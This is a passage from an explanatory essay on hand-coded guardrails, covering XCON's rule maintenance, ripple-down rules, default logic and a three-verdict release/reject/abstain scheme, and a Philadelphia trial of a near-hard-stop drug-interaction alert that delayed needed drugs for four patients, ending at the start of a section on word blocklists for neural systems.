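| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | Second configurations, project orders, room layout |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US, some other machines |
| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family as well |
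| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

Not all of this growth came from exceptions. Bobrow and colleagues classified about 2,500 rules that Digital had added to the original system by 1986. Just under half refined what XCON already did, and the rest covered new types of computer or new tasks.

If half of 6,200 rules change each year, the maintainers have to revise about 60 a week. Only some of these revisions fix original mistakes, because a correct rule can become wrong when the company changes a product. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed annually. According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in RIME,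 a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

The work also required specialists. Digital planned a group of twelve for its first year of managing R1, and those who maintained the program needed about three months to learn its language. Polit reports that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the system. He says maintenance is probably the largest cost of any expert system.

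Digital thought the effort worthwhile. Bobrow and colleagues put it at more than 50 person-years in total and report that XCON configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders by 1986. Customers paid only once their machines worked, so fewer missing components meant earlier payment. XCON's consistent style also let the factory organise its work around more standard orders, and the technical editors could concentrate on the interesting ones. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, lists 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98% and estimated savings of $25 million a year. Digital went on to build other configuration systems, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) describes a decade of lessons from them.

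Even 98% accuracy would leave 1,600 faulty configurations among 80,000, and McDermott worried that Digital's managers expected none. They thought of R1 as a program that would eventually be finished, but McDermott compared it to an expert, who keeps learning and making mistakes.

### If XCON had been a checker

XCON's mistakes were easier to find than a guardrail's. Someone had to check each configuration or build from it, and would normally notice a fault. When a guardrail blocks a valid output, there may be nothing left to examine, and the maintainers depend on complaints from users who may not know what blocked it. Digital had the faulty diagrams, a standard report form and an engineer to investigate, and it still received reports on 40% of orders in the first year.

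XCON was most like a guardrail when it checked the customer's order. For example, if an order contained more than two memory controllers, one rule excluded the extra ones and left a note for the salesperson about the limit. PROSE, a later program at AT&T, could check entire configurations that customers had drawn up themselves. A clerk typed in the list of materials, and PROSE tested whether it formed a valid product.

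Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and Wright and colleagues stress that a configurator is much less useful if customers cannot order new features through it. A checker with outdated rules would reject valid orders for the newest products, even if its rules were right for every product that existed when they were written. These rejections would be rare only until the new products started to sell. Rule packs for AI agents could become outdated in the same way when the agents get new tools.

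### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton, a computer scientist in Sydney, and his colleagues developed the ripple-down rules method to make this kind of maintenance easier. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains that earlier approaches largely neglected maintenance because people expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model. Compton's group assumed that experts would keep finding errors and designed the software around correcting them.

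Each ripple-down rule is stored with the case that prompted someone to write it. When the system gives a wrong answer, the expert compares the new case with the one stored for the rule that produced the answer and chooses a feature that distinguishes them. That feature becomes the condition of a new rule, which the software stores with the new case and attaches to the original rule as an exception. The software checks the exception only when it reaches the original rule again.

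Suppose a system follows the tetracycline rule and withholds these drugs from children under 8, and the stored case is a five-year-old with an ear infection. When the system withholds doxycycline from a six-year-old with suspected spotted fever, a doctor marks the answer as wrong. The doctor chooses "suspected spotted fever" as the difference between the two cases, and the software adds an exception that recommends doxycycline. The five-year-old would get the same answer as before, because the exception does not apply to ear infections. The stored cases also provide something like the record Clancey wanted of how an earlier version of the rule fell short in use.

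McDermott also corrected R1 by adding a condition to a copy of the faulty rule, but the copy then competed with all the other rules for the same subtask. A ripple-down exception can affect only the cases that reach its parent rule, so the expert can add one without understanding the rest of the system. The likely disadvantage is repetition, because if two rules need the same exception, the expert has to discover and enter it twice.

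*Ripple down rules*, a paper on the medical use of the method, describes maintenance as a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations. The main evidence is PEIRS, a system that added interpretive comments to laboratory reports, such as those on thyroid function, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. In its first nine months, it acquired more than 950 rules, or about five per working day. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of routine duties and needed no programming skills. About 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day received comments. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

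This compares well with Digital's group of twelve, but after those nine months PEIRS was less than a sixth of XCON's size in 1987. Choosing a comment for a blood test is also simpler than fitting 90 components together, and the meaning of a thyroid result presumably changes more slowly than a computer catalogue.

The method also depends on an expert noticing the error. A pathologist who reads the reports can do this, but nobody can read every output of a busy system. A 1996 paper from Compton's group, *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, describes an attempt to make a system detect when a case was beyond its competence and ask for help, an ability that McCarthy had found missing in programs like MYCIN. A system that was nearly always right would occasionally warn that someone should check its output.

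## Default logic and the difference between false and unknown

While Digital's engineers were adding exceptions to XCON one at a time, researchers were trying to work out how a rule can have exceptions. In their standard example, people who know only that Tweety is a bird assume that it flies, then drop the assumption when they learn that it is a penguin. Ordinary logic does not allow a new fact to overturn an earlier conclusion. The logics that do allow this also distinguish between an output that a rule has shown to be unacceptable and one that nobody has shown to be acceptable, which guardrails often confuse.

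### Why "all birds fly" breaks

Suppose a program contains four statements: all birds fly, all penguins are birds, no penguin flies, and Tweety is a penguin. These statements imply both that Tweety flies, because penguins are birds, and that Tweety does not fly. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could also prove that Tweety is a fish.

Amending the rule to "all birds except penguins fly" still leaves out ostriches. In *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* (1989), David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, adds roast ducks and unhatched chicks. McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes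 the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition.

A list of exceptions will therefore leave something out, and it makes the rule hard to use in ordinary cases. In classical logic, nobody can conclude that Tweety flies without first proving that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not roasted and so on.

McCarthy also imagines giving someone the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would set aside all such objections without listing them.

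### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added, because the original proof remains valid. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can make you withdraw a conclusion. McCarthy gives an everyday example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of the 1984 lecture in which he discussed MYCIN. If you know a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a ride. You change your mind when you hear that the car is being repaired, and change it back when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

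Raymond Reiter published one of the best-known formal versions in 1980. A default rule in Reiter's logic has three parts: a prerequisite, a consistency condition (Reiter's term was "justification") and a conclusion. If the prerequisite holds and nothing contradicts the consistency condition, the conclusion follows. The rule for birds is

bird(*x*) : flies(*x*) / flies(*x*)

In words, if *x* is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that *x* flies, conclude that *x* flies.

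If the program has only the fact that Tweety is a bird, the prerequisite holds. Nothing implies that Tweety does not fly, so the consistency condition also holds, and the program concludes that Tweety flies.

Now suppose the program is given the facts that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. Tweety is a bird, so the prerequisite holds. But the facts imply that Tweety does not fly, so the consistency condition fails and the default rule does not apply. The program concludes that Tweety does not fly, without contradiction and without anyone having to edit the rule about birds.

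The consistency condition applies to everything the program ends up concluding as well as to the facts it starts from. Reiter called this finished set of conclusions an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that the definition is therefore circular, so in general one has to guess an extension and then check it. Some rules have no extension. For example, the rule "if it is consistent that nobody has objected, conclude that somebody has objected" makes its own condition false as soon as it applies. Rules like the one about birds, whose consistency condition is the same as their conclusion, always have at least one extension.

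### Abnormal birds and narrower rules

McCarthy wrote the rule as "every bird that is not abnormal flies". TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) points out that classical logic still can't conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety might be abnormal. McCarthy's method, called circumscription, adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. If the only given fact is that Tweety is a bird, nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. Someone can later add the statement that ostriches are abnormal without changing anything else.

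A penguin is an unusual bird because it does not fly, but it still has wings. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, treats abnormality in different aspects separately, so an exception about a penguin's flight need not affect the conclusion that it has wings. Logicians call it the drowning problem when one exception cancels every other expectation about a case. A guardrail has a similar fault if it flags the rest of an output as suspect because of one odd feature.

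Some exceptions also hold only most of the time. If the program contains the default rules "birds usually fly" and "penguins usually don't", both could apply to a penguin. The specificity principle gives priority to the rule about the narrower class, as R1 did when choosing between rules for power supplies. It also handles exceptions to exceptions, for example that mammals usually don't fly, bats do, and baby bats don't. Poole later argued, in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief* (1990), that handling specificity requires distinguishing background knowledge from what one happens to know about the particular case.

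Reiter's rules do not include this preference, so an author who wants it has to add it. One way is to extend the consistency condition, as in "if it is consistent that the bird flies and is not a penguin, conclude that it flies". Poole shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program concludes that a person's left arm is usable if it is consistent that the arm is usable and not broken, and has the same rule for the right arm. It also has the fact that one of Matt's arms is broken, but not which one. It is consistent that the left arm is usable and not broken, since the broken arm may be the right one, so the program concludes that the left arm is usable. By the same reasoning, it concludes that the right arm is usable too, despite the fact that one is broken, which in a guardrail would be a miss.

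### Two rules in conflict

Specificity cannot settle every conflict. In an example known as the Nixon diamond, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group contains the other, so neither rule is more specific. There are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

Sceptical inference accepts only what holds in every extension, so it yields no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. This is a formal model of abstaining when the rules support both answers. Credulous inference accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, so either answer is permissible, and anyone who needs to act must choose between them on other grounds.

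The blocked pom.xml could produce the same kind of conflict. Text that matches published code is usually copied, but a build file usually involves no objectionable copying, and a pom.xml that matches published code falls under both rules. A sceptical filter would abstain, perhaps by showing the file with a warning. A filter that always gave the first rule priority would reject the file. A rule specifically about build files that match published code would take priority over both because it is narrower.

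Sometimes both sides of a conflict support the same conclusion. Suppose Quakers are usually doves, Republicans are usually hawks, and both doves and hawks are usually political. Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, then seems to be political either way, although each argument depends on a step that the other contradicts. The philosopher John Horty, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, would accept such a conclusion when it is valuable compared with the harm of being wrong, and avoid it as that harm increases. The same choice would arise in a code filter if two rules disagreed about which licence covered a passage but both licences allowed its use.

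### Failing to prove something and proving it false

A travel agent searches a database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none and tells the client that there isn't one. The database has no entry stating that the flight doesn't exist, so the agent is relying on the closed-world assumption, which treats as false anything that cannot be shown to be true. The assumption is reasonable if the database lists every flight.

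A guardrail that permits only listed items assumes that anything unlisted is unacceptable, so it rejects every legitimate item missing from the list. A blocklist makes the opposite assumption, so omissions let harmful items through. When a blocklist rejects something legitimate, the usual reason is that an entry is too broad, like the rule "all birds fly".

Early logic programs, which consist of if-then rules, had only one kind of "not", which meant that the program had failed to prove something. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed adding a second kind, for things the program can prove false. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024) describes their account, in which "not *p*" means that *p* is not known to be true and "¬*p*" means that *p* is false.

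Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, illustrate the difference with a railway crossing. Suppose the rule for drivers is "cross if not train". A driver who has not looked has no evidence of a train, so the rule permits crossing. Under the rule "cross if ¬train", the driver has to wait until they have evidence that no train is coming, for example from looking along the track.

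In other cases the weaker "not" is the right choice. A court should acquit a defendant if nobody has proved guilt, even if nobody has proved innocence. The choice of negation determines who bears the burden of proof, and a programmer can easily make it without noticing. In Python, the condition "if not approved" is true both when someone has recorded a refusal and when the field is empty. If the next line blocks the output, a missing record has the same effect as a refusal.

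With two kinds of negation, a program can answer a question about *p* in three ways. It answers "yes" if its conclusions include *p*, "no" if they include ¬*p*, and "unknown" if they include neither. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a program with one rule, "*q* is false if there is no evidence that *p* is true". Nothing in the program supports *p*, so *q* is false. Nothing shows that *p* is false either, so the answer about *p* is "unknown".

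The closed-world assumption then becomes a rule that an author can choose to add:

¬*p* ← not *p*

The closed-world assumption is the rule "if *p* is not known to be true, conclude that it is false". A rule writer can add it for flights, where the list is complete, and leave it out for trains, where the list may be incomplete.

### Three verdicts

Alferes and colleagues apply the distinction to an employer, who should hire clearly qualified candidates, reject clearly unqualified ones and interview the rest. In classical logic, every candidate either is or is not qualified, so the employer must hire or reject even those whose qualifications are unknown, rather than interview them.

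The same scheme gives an output guardrail three verdicts:

| What the rules establish | Logical form | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The output is acceptable | acceptable | Release |
| The output is unacceptable | ¬acceptable | Reject |
| Neither | not acceptable, and not ¬acceptable | Abstain |

If strict rules establish that an output is both acceptable and unacceptable, the rules contain a mistake that someone has to correct. If they establish neither, a guardrail with only two verdicts still has to reject or release the output. Rejecting such outputs causes false rejections when they are legitimate, and releasing them causes misses when they are not.

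MYCIN ignored any prohibition that depended on a missing fact, so in effect it released prescriptions it could not fully check. A prescription checker with three verdicts could distinguish a child shown to be under 8, a patient shown to be 8 or over, and a patient of unknown age. When the age was unknown, it could warn the doctor that it could not check the age limit.

Alferes and colleagues give a longer example, in which a university evaluates its staff. The university gives a positive evaluation to good researchers whom it believes to be good teachers, and a negative one to staff whom it believes to be poor teachers or not to be good researchers. Anyone whose status is unsettled goes to further review. Keith and Paul have written many papers together, so at least one of them is a good researcher, but nobody knows which. Both go to further review. If the university then learns that Paul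 is a poor researcher, it gives him a negative evaluation and gives Keith, who has a teaching award, a positive one. The initial information about Keith and Paul has the same either-or form as the facts about Matt's arms, but here the system postpones the decision until it has more information.

Mary also has a teaching award, but her file contains no evidence of good research, so the rules give her a negative evaluation. They treat the missing evidence as evidence that she has done no good research. This is fair if the file is complete, but it is a false rejection if someone forgot to add her publications. The rules did not use the third verdict for Mary, although the system allowed it.

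### What the logic leaves to people

Default logic makes exceptions easy to add, but someone still has to notice them. If a database records Tweety only as a bird, default logic concludes that Tweety flies, whatever kind of bird Tweety is, because its consistency check cannot distinguish an unrecorded exception from one that does not exist. McCarthy acknowledged that the result is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account.

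This limits how much the third verdict can help rare legitimate cases. It helps where no rule applies or where rules conflict, but a rare case often falls under a rule that is too broad. If a strict rule makes any match with published code unacceptable, a matching pom.xml is "shown unacceptable", and the system has no reason to abstain. To prevent this, the rule's writers would have had to write "usually unacceptable" and supply a reason for accepting such a match.

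A default rule also omits how often it is right and how much harm an error would do. "Birds usually fly" and "there is usually no train" have the same form, although a mistake about the train could kill someone. McCarthy considered probabilities but thought defaults were still needed. People planning to cross a river do not estimate the chance of a sea monster, because they never consider one. They need a way to infer the normal situation before they can assign probabilities to departures from it. This is a good argument for having defaults, but it does not settle when to act on them. McCarthy says that a program might carry out its plan at once or look for further facts first, and the choice surely depends on how much harm an error would do.

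Circumscription can also be hard to compute. It uses second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects, and no procedure can find every valid conclusion in that logic. Researchers have dealt with this largely by using more restricted languages. In answer set programming, which Lierler describes, one program replaces the variables in the rules with particular objects, and another searches for sets of conclusions that fit the rules. People use answer set programming for difficult search problems, so a few dozen rules about a single output should be manageable, but a filter that has to work as fast as Copilot's might still need something simpler.

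### When every case is unusual

Poole's objection is more fundamental and starts from the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

Poole found that default reasoning leads to the same paradox without any numbers. Suppose a program has a list of all the kinds of bird, and its only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird. Birds usually fly, so Tweety is presumably not an emu or a penguin. Birds are usually of a certain size, so it is not a hummingbird. They usually nest in trees, so it is not a sandpiper, which nests on the ground. If every kind except the canary is exceptional in some way, the program concludes that Tweety is a canary. If someone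 then adds that canaries are unusually brightly coloured, no kind of bird is left, so at least one of the default assumptions must be wrong, and nothing indicates which. This fact about the colour of canaries stops a sceptical system from concluding that Tweety flies.

Poole proved that no system of default reasoning can have all four of the following properties, and identified which approaches give up each one.

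| Property | Given up by |
|---|---|
| If "birds fly" is a default and Tweety is known only to be a bird, the system concludes that Tweety flies | Circumscription, and sceptical inference from extensions |
| If the system concludes *a* and concludes *b*, it concludes "*a* and *b*" | Many systems based on probability, and credulous inference |
| The system can express either-or facts and any defaults that do not directly conflict | Inheritance networks, which contain only links such as "penguins are birds" |
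| The system never concludes anything known to be false | No system Poole knew of |

To prove this, suppose that birds have several features by default, but every bird lacks at least one of them. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the first property in the table lets us conclude separately that Tweety has each feature, and the second lets us conclude that Tweety has them all. This contradicts the fact that every bird lacks at least one, which violates the fourth property.

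A sceptical guardrail lacks the first property, because it could begin to abstain even on plain cases as developers record more kinds of exception. Abstaining whenever an output is unusual in any respect would be no better. If outputs vary in 100 independent respects, and 99% are normal in each, only about 37% are normal in all of them, and the other 63% would go to a reviewer.

Poole considered it an empirical question whether the problem would arise in practice, but he had discovered it while using a working system called Theorist and expected it to be normal in large databases. Ranking the defaults by priority only moves the damage to whichever default ranks lowest. Poole also doubted that any technical repair could handle both the birds and the broken arms, because the two problems have nearly the same structure but people want a conclusion about Tweety and none about Matt's arms.

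A third reply treats defaults as conventions of communication. In an example from McCarthy's lecture, a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, so a judge would side with the customer. If the builder adds a top and the customer refuses to pay because the bird is a penguin, the judge would side with the builder, since the customer should have mentioned the penguin. On this view, whoever adds Tweety to the database must also say how Tweety is unusual, and conflicting extensions show that someone has not done so. Poole accepted that this view is consistent and described how Theorist could detect such conflicts and ask the user to cancel a default. The convention view suits a database with careful maintainers better than a guardrail, because a guardrail's users seldom know which features of their outputs the rules treat as exceptional.

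Poole favoured comparing the arguments on each side. The argument that Tweety flies is short: Tweety is a bird, and birds fly. The argument against it has to rule out every kind of flying bird by size, nesting habits and colour. Preferring the more direct argument preserves the conclusion that Tweety flies, provided that nobody then combines all such conclusions into one. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, later proposed a way to tell cases structured like the lottery paradox from others. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argued that Pollock's theory also fails on the paradox, and blamed sceptical inference itself.

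Probability theory avoids the paradox by not treating "very likely" as "true". Each ticket is very likely to lose, but the probability that all of them lose is zero. Tweety very probably flies, even though it is certain to be unusual in some way. A guardrail that worked this way would need an estimate of how often each of its rules is right, which a hand-coded rule does not contain.

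## Drug-order alerts and a trial of a near-hard stop

Researchers have collected many estimates of how often hand-coded rules are right when they check hospital drug orders. These orders come from doctors and nurse practitioners, not from a neural network, but the rules are worth studying because a team in Philadelphia tested an unusually strict one in a randomised trial and watched for patients who went without a drug they needed.

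### From warning to block

In many hospitals, clinicians order drugs on a computer, and the software checks each order against the patient's record. A typical interaction rule names two drugs. If the patient is already taking one and the clinician orders the other, a message interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping one of the drugs. Because the alert appears after the clinician has chosen the drug, the clinician knows that a rule has fired, whereas MYCIN's tetracycline rule could remove a drug before the doctor saw any advice.

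Most of these alerts are soft stops. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses "hard stop" broadly, to include blocks that a user can lift by taking a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls such a block a "nearly hard stop" and describes the way to lift it as deliberately inconvenient.

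### The trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered this interaction one of the very few that research had shown to matter, so the rule had a better basis than most. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already called clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing both.

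Strom's team published the trial in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that the team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or the usual phone call. In the alert group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs, and clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

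The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it was sure the alert would work and thought withholding it from the control group might be wrong. Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that this amounted to calling the hospital's usual care unethical. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended harm.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual phone call |
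|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Orders for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Patients whose orders met the rule | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed (silent in the control group) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the near-hard stop, after adjusting for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same person. The effect was largest in the first three months, then steadily declined, but the groups still differed when the trial ended.

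The team counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This measure cannot distinguish a clinician who avoided a dangerous combination from one who gave up on a drug the patient needed. The team may also have counted some compliant clinicians as failures, because the message told anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. According to HealthExec, clinicians reordered warfarin in 78 of the 83 failures, and some may have been following that instruction. But warfarin also made up most of the reorders in the control group, where nobody saw the message.

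### The four patients

The monthly checks identified four patients in the alert group whose treatment had gone wrong. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively when they should have. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the patients' records, the researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about six months after it began.

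Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The two statements are compatible if going without a necessary drug counts as harm even when the patient has no bad outcome.

The four cases amount to about one in every thousand orders that clinicians in the alert group placed for either drug. But the rule affected only 52 patients, so the four cases were one in 13 of those affected.

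The two patients who went without warfarin also show that a rule can be right about a drug combination and still lead to the wrong treatment. Perhaps neither should have had both drugs, but the software blocked whichever one the clinician ordered second, even if the patient needed it more. To treat such a patient properly, someone had to decide which drug to keep and what to use instead of the other.

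### Why the override did not help them

Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The second option was quick, but it covered only that one reason, and clinicians used it for just seven alerts.

The message, as Strom and Schinnar reproduce it, mentions only the phone call, and suggests it only to clinicians who urgently need the antibiotic. Its only instruction to clinicians ordering warfarin is to discontinue the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient needed warfarin at once could still have called the pharmacy, but would have had to think of it unprompted. The critically ill patient may even have qualified for the quick route. If the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis*, the patient went without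 it even though the designers had foreseen the case and provided for it.

A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, so the length of the call cannot explain why two patients waited three days. More likely, nobody made the call or nobody followed it up. A resident who reads that a combination is "completely prohibited" may not realise that this patient is an exception. One who does realise it may put off the call until after the ward round, then forget or go off duty. Because the software never processed the order, the next doctor may see no sign that anyone wanted the drug. The block takes effect automatically, but the override works only if a busy person completes several steps before the patient needs the treatment.

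An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai has addressed this risk with a time limit. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the hospital's software, which checks outpatient prescriptions against hand-coded rules at three levels. A reminder only informs the doctor, while a mandatory alert requires the doctor to revise the prescription. After a warning, the doctor must either revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it, which a pharmacist reviews if one is online. If the pharmacist does not answer within 30 seconds, the software releases the prescription, as it did in 295 of 1,384 reviews in 2024. In Philadelphia, an order stayed blocked if nobody acted. The Shanghai time limit protects patients who need an unusual prescription, but it also lets through some prescriptions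 that a pharmacist would have refused.

### Soft alerts and alert fatigue

Strom's team tried a near-hard stop because clinicians were ignoring softer alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In these studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking the patient's chart against guidelines.

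| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

The range for interactions, 0% to 95%, is too wide for any single figure to be meaningful. Judges within a study generally agreed, but each study used its own criteria, so the range probably reflects differences in the criteria as well as in the alerts.

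A clinician can override an alert and still act on it. Two of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If a doctor prescribes two interacting drugs and arranges extra blood tests because of the warning, the software still records an override. But of the 23 studies, the five that looked at adverse drug events all linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in them.

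These figures also show roughly what would happen if a hospital turned its soft alerts into hard stops. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. If nobody could override the alerts, about 76 of every 100 would become false rejections, and about 14 would stop a bad order that clinicians now push through. That is more than five false rejections for each additional bad order stopped, although preventing one serious bleed may matter more than avoiding five delays.

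Many alerts are unnecessary partly because serious errors are rare. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from US pharmacies contain an error, but only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. Clinicians who see unnecessary alerts all day begin to dismiss all alerts without considering them, which researchers call alert fatigue. But an alert can still have an effect when people read it for only a few seconds. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a study of prescribing for sinus infections, clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, and the share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

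### Tailored alerts and firmer ones

One response to alert fatigue is to show fewer alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive care patients in which the software warned only about drug interactions that mattered in that setting. Staff gave 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Removing the less important warnings seems to have made clinicians more likely to act on the rest.

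Another approach is to give the rule more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers. The alerts appeared only for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, which is low compared with the rates in Poly's review. Nearly all the overrides concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and about 4% of those for other patients.

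A programmer could add a condition to the rule that checks whether the patient has taken the drug before. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines this idea for allergies, using records of earlier doses to find alerts about drugs the patient has already received. A previous dose without a reaction is good evidence against an allergy, but the condition would suit some other rules less well, because a patient who tolerated a few days of a painkiller could still be harmed by taking it for months.

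Firmer alerts reduce the share of prescriptions that go through unchanged. In the Shanghai hospital, doctors abandoned or changed 0.99% of prescriptions flagged with a reminder, 54.2% of those with a warning and 96.91% of those at the mandatory level. Tang and colleagues call this the interception success rate, but it does not measure whether the original prescriptions were wrong. The software labels a prescription "irrational" when it breaks a rule, so editing a rule changes which prescriptions get the label. Before April 2024, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the dose of one nasal spray. After pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, it flagged 3,022 in May. Doctors withdrew or changed about 85% of the prescriptions flagged for that spray over the year, which suggests they either agreed with the new rule or found it easier to comply.

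Doctors in radiation oncology, by contrast, went ahead with 98% of their flagged prescriptions. Their patients may need drugs for purposes the general rules do not list, but the hospital may also have given these flags a lower level.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing. The share was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among other designs (50 of 56). Only three of the 13 trials reported patient outcomes. Two found a benefit, and the third, Strom's, did not. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

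### What four cases can establish

Four delays are too few to measure a rate well. If 4 of 52 patients had a delay, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Even if no patient in the control group had one, chance alone would put all four in the same group about 12% of the time. The evidence against the alert therefore comes less from comparing the groups than from the patients' records. The researchers used those records to judge that the alert had caused or probably caused each delay.

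Stopping early made this problem only slightly worse. The team had planned seven months and completed about six, and at the same pace another month would have added about nine patients to the alert group. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, but the patient sample was small because few patients needed both drugs. The trial would probably have missed a rarer harm. If the alert had seriously delayed treatment for one in 200 affected patients, a trial with 52 of them would have had only about a 23% chance of including such a delay.

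The trial also could not show whether the alert did more good than harm. The team knew how often the alert changed prescribing, but not how many bleeds it prevented. Strom and Schinnar point out that counting the bleeds would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. AHRQ found the same gap across the field, where studies generally measure the benefits and harms of alerts in different places.

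A few cases can still prove that a type of failure exists. Four patients were enough to refute the ethics board's view, before the trial, that the alert was so obviously beneficial that withholding it might be wrong. Strom's team knew about these patients only because the board had required someone to look for such cases. Otherwise, the team might have reported only the improvement in prescribing.

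## Word and name blocklists on neural systems

The simplest output guardrail is a blocklist. Software checks a neural network's output against a list of words, names or labels and stops the output if anything matches. Companies have put blocklists on chatbots, photo apps and coding assistants, sometimes after a serious mistake. Users and reporters have mostly had to find out for themselves what the software was blocking.

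### What a string match leaves out

A typical word filter converts a text to lower case, splits it into words and looks for each listed word or phrase. If it finds one, it blocks the whole text, regardless of what the text means.

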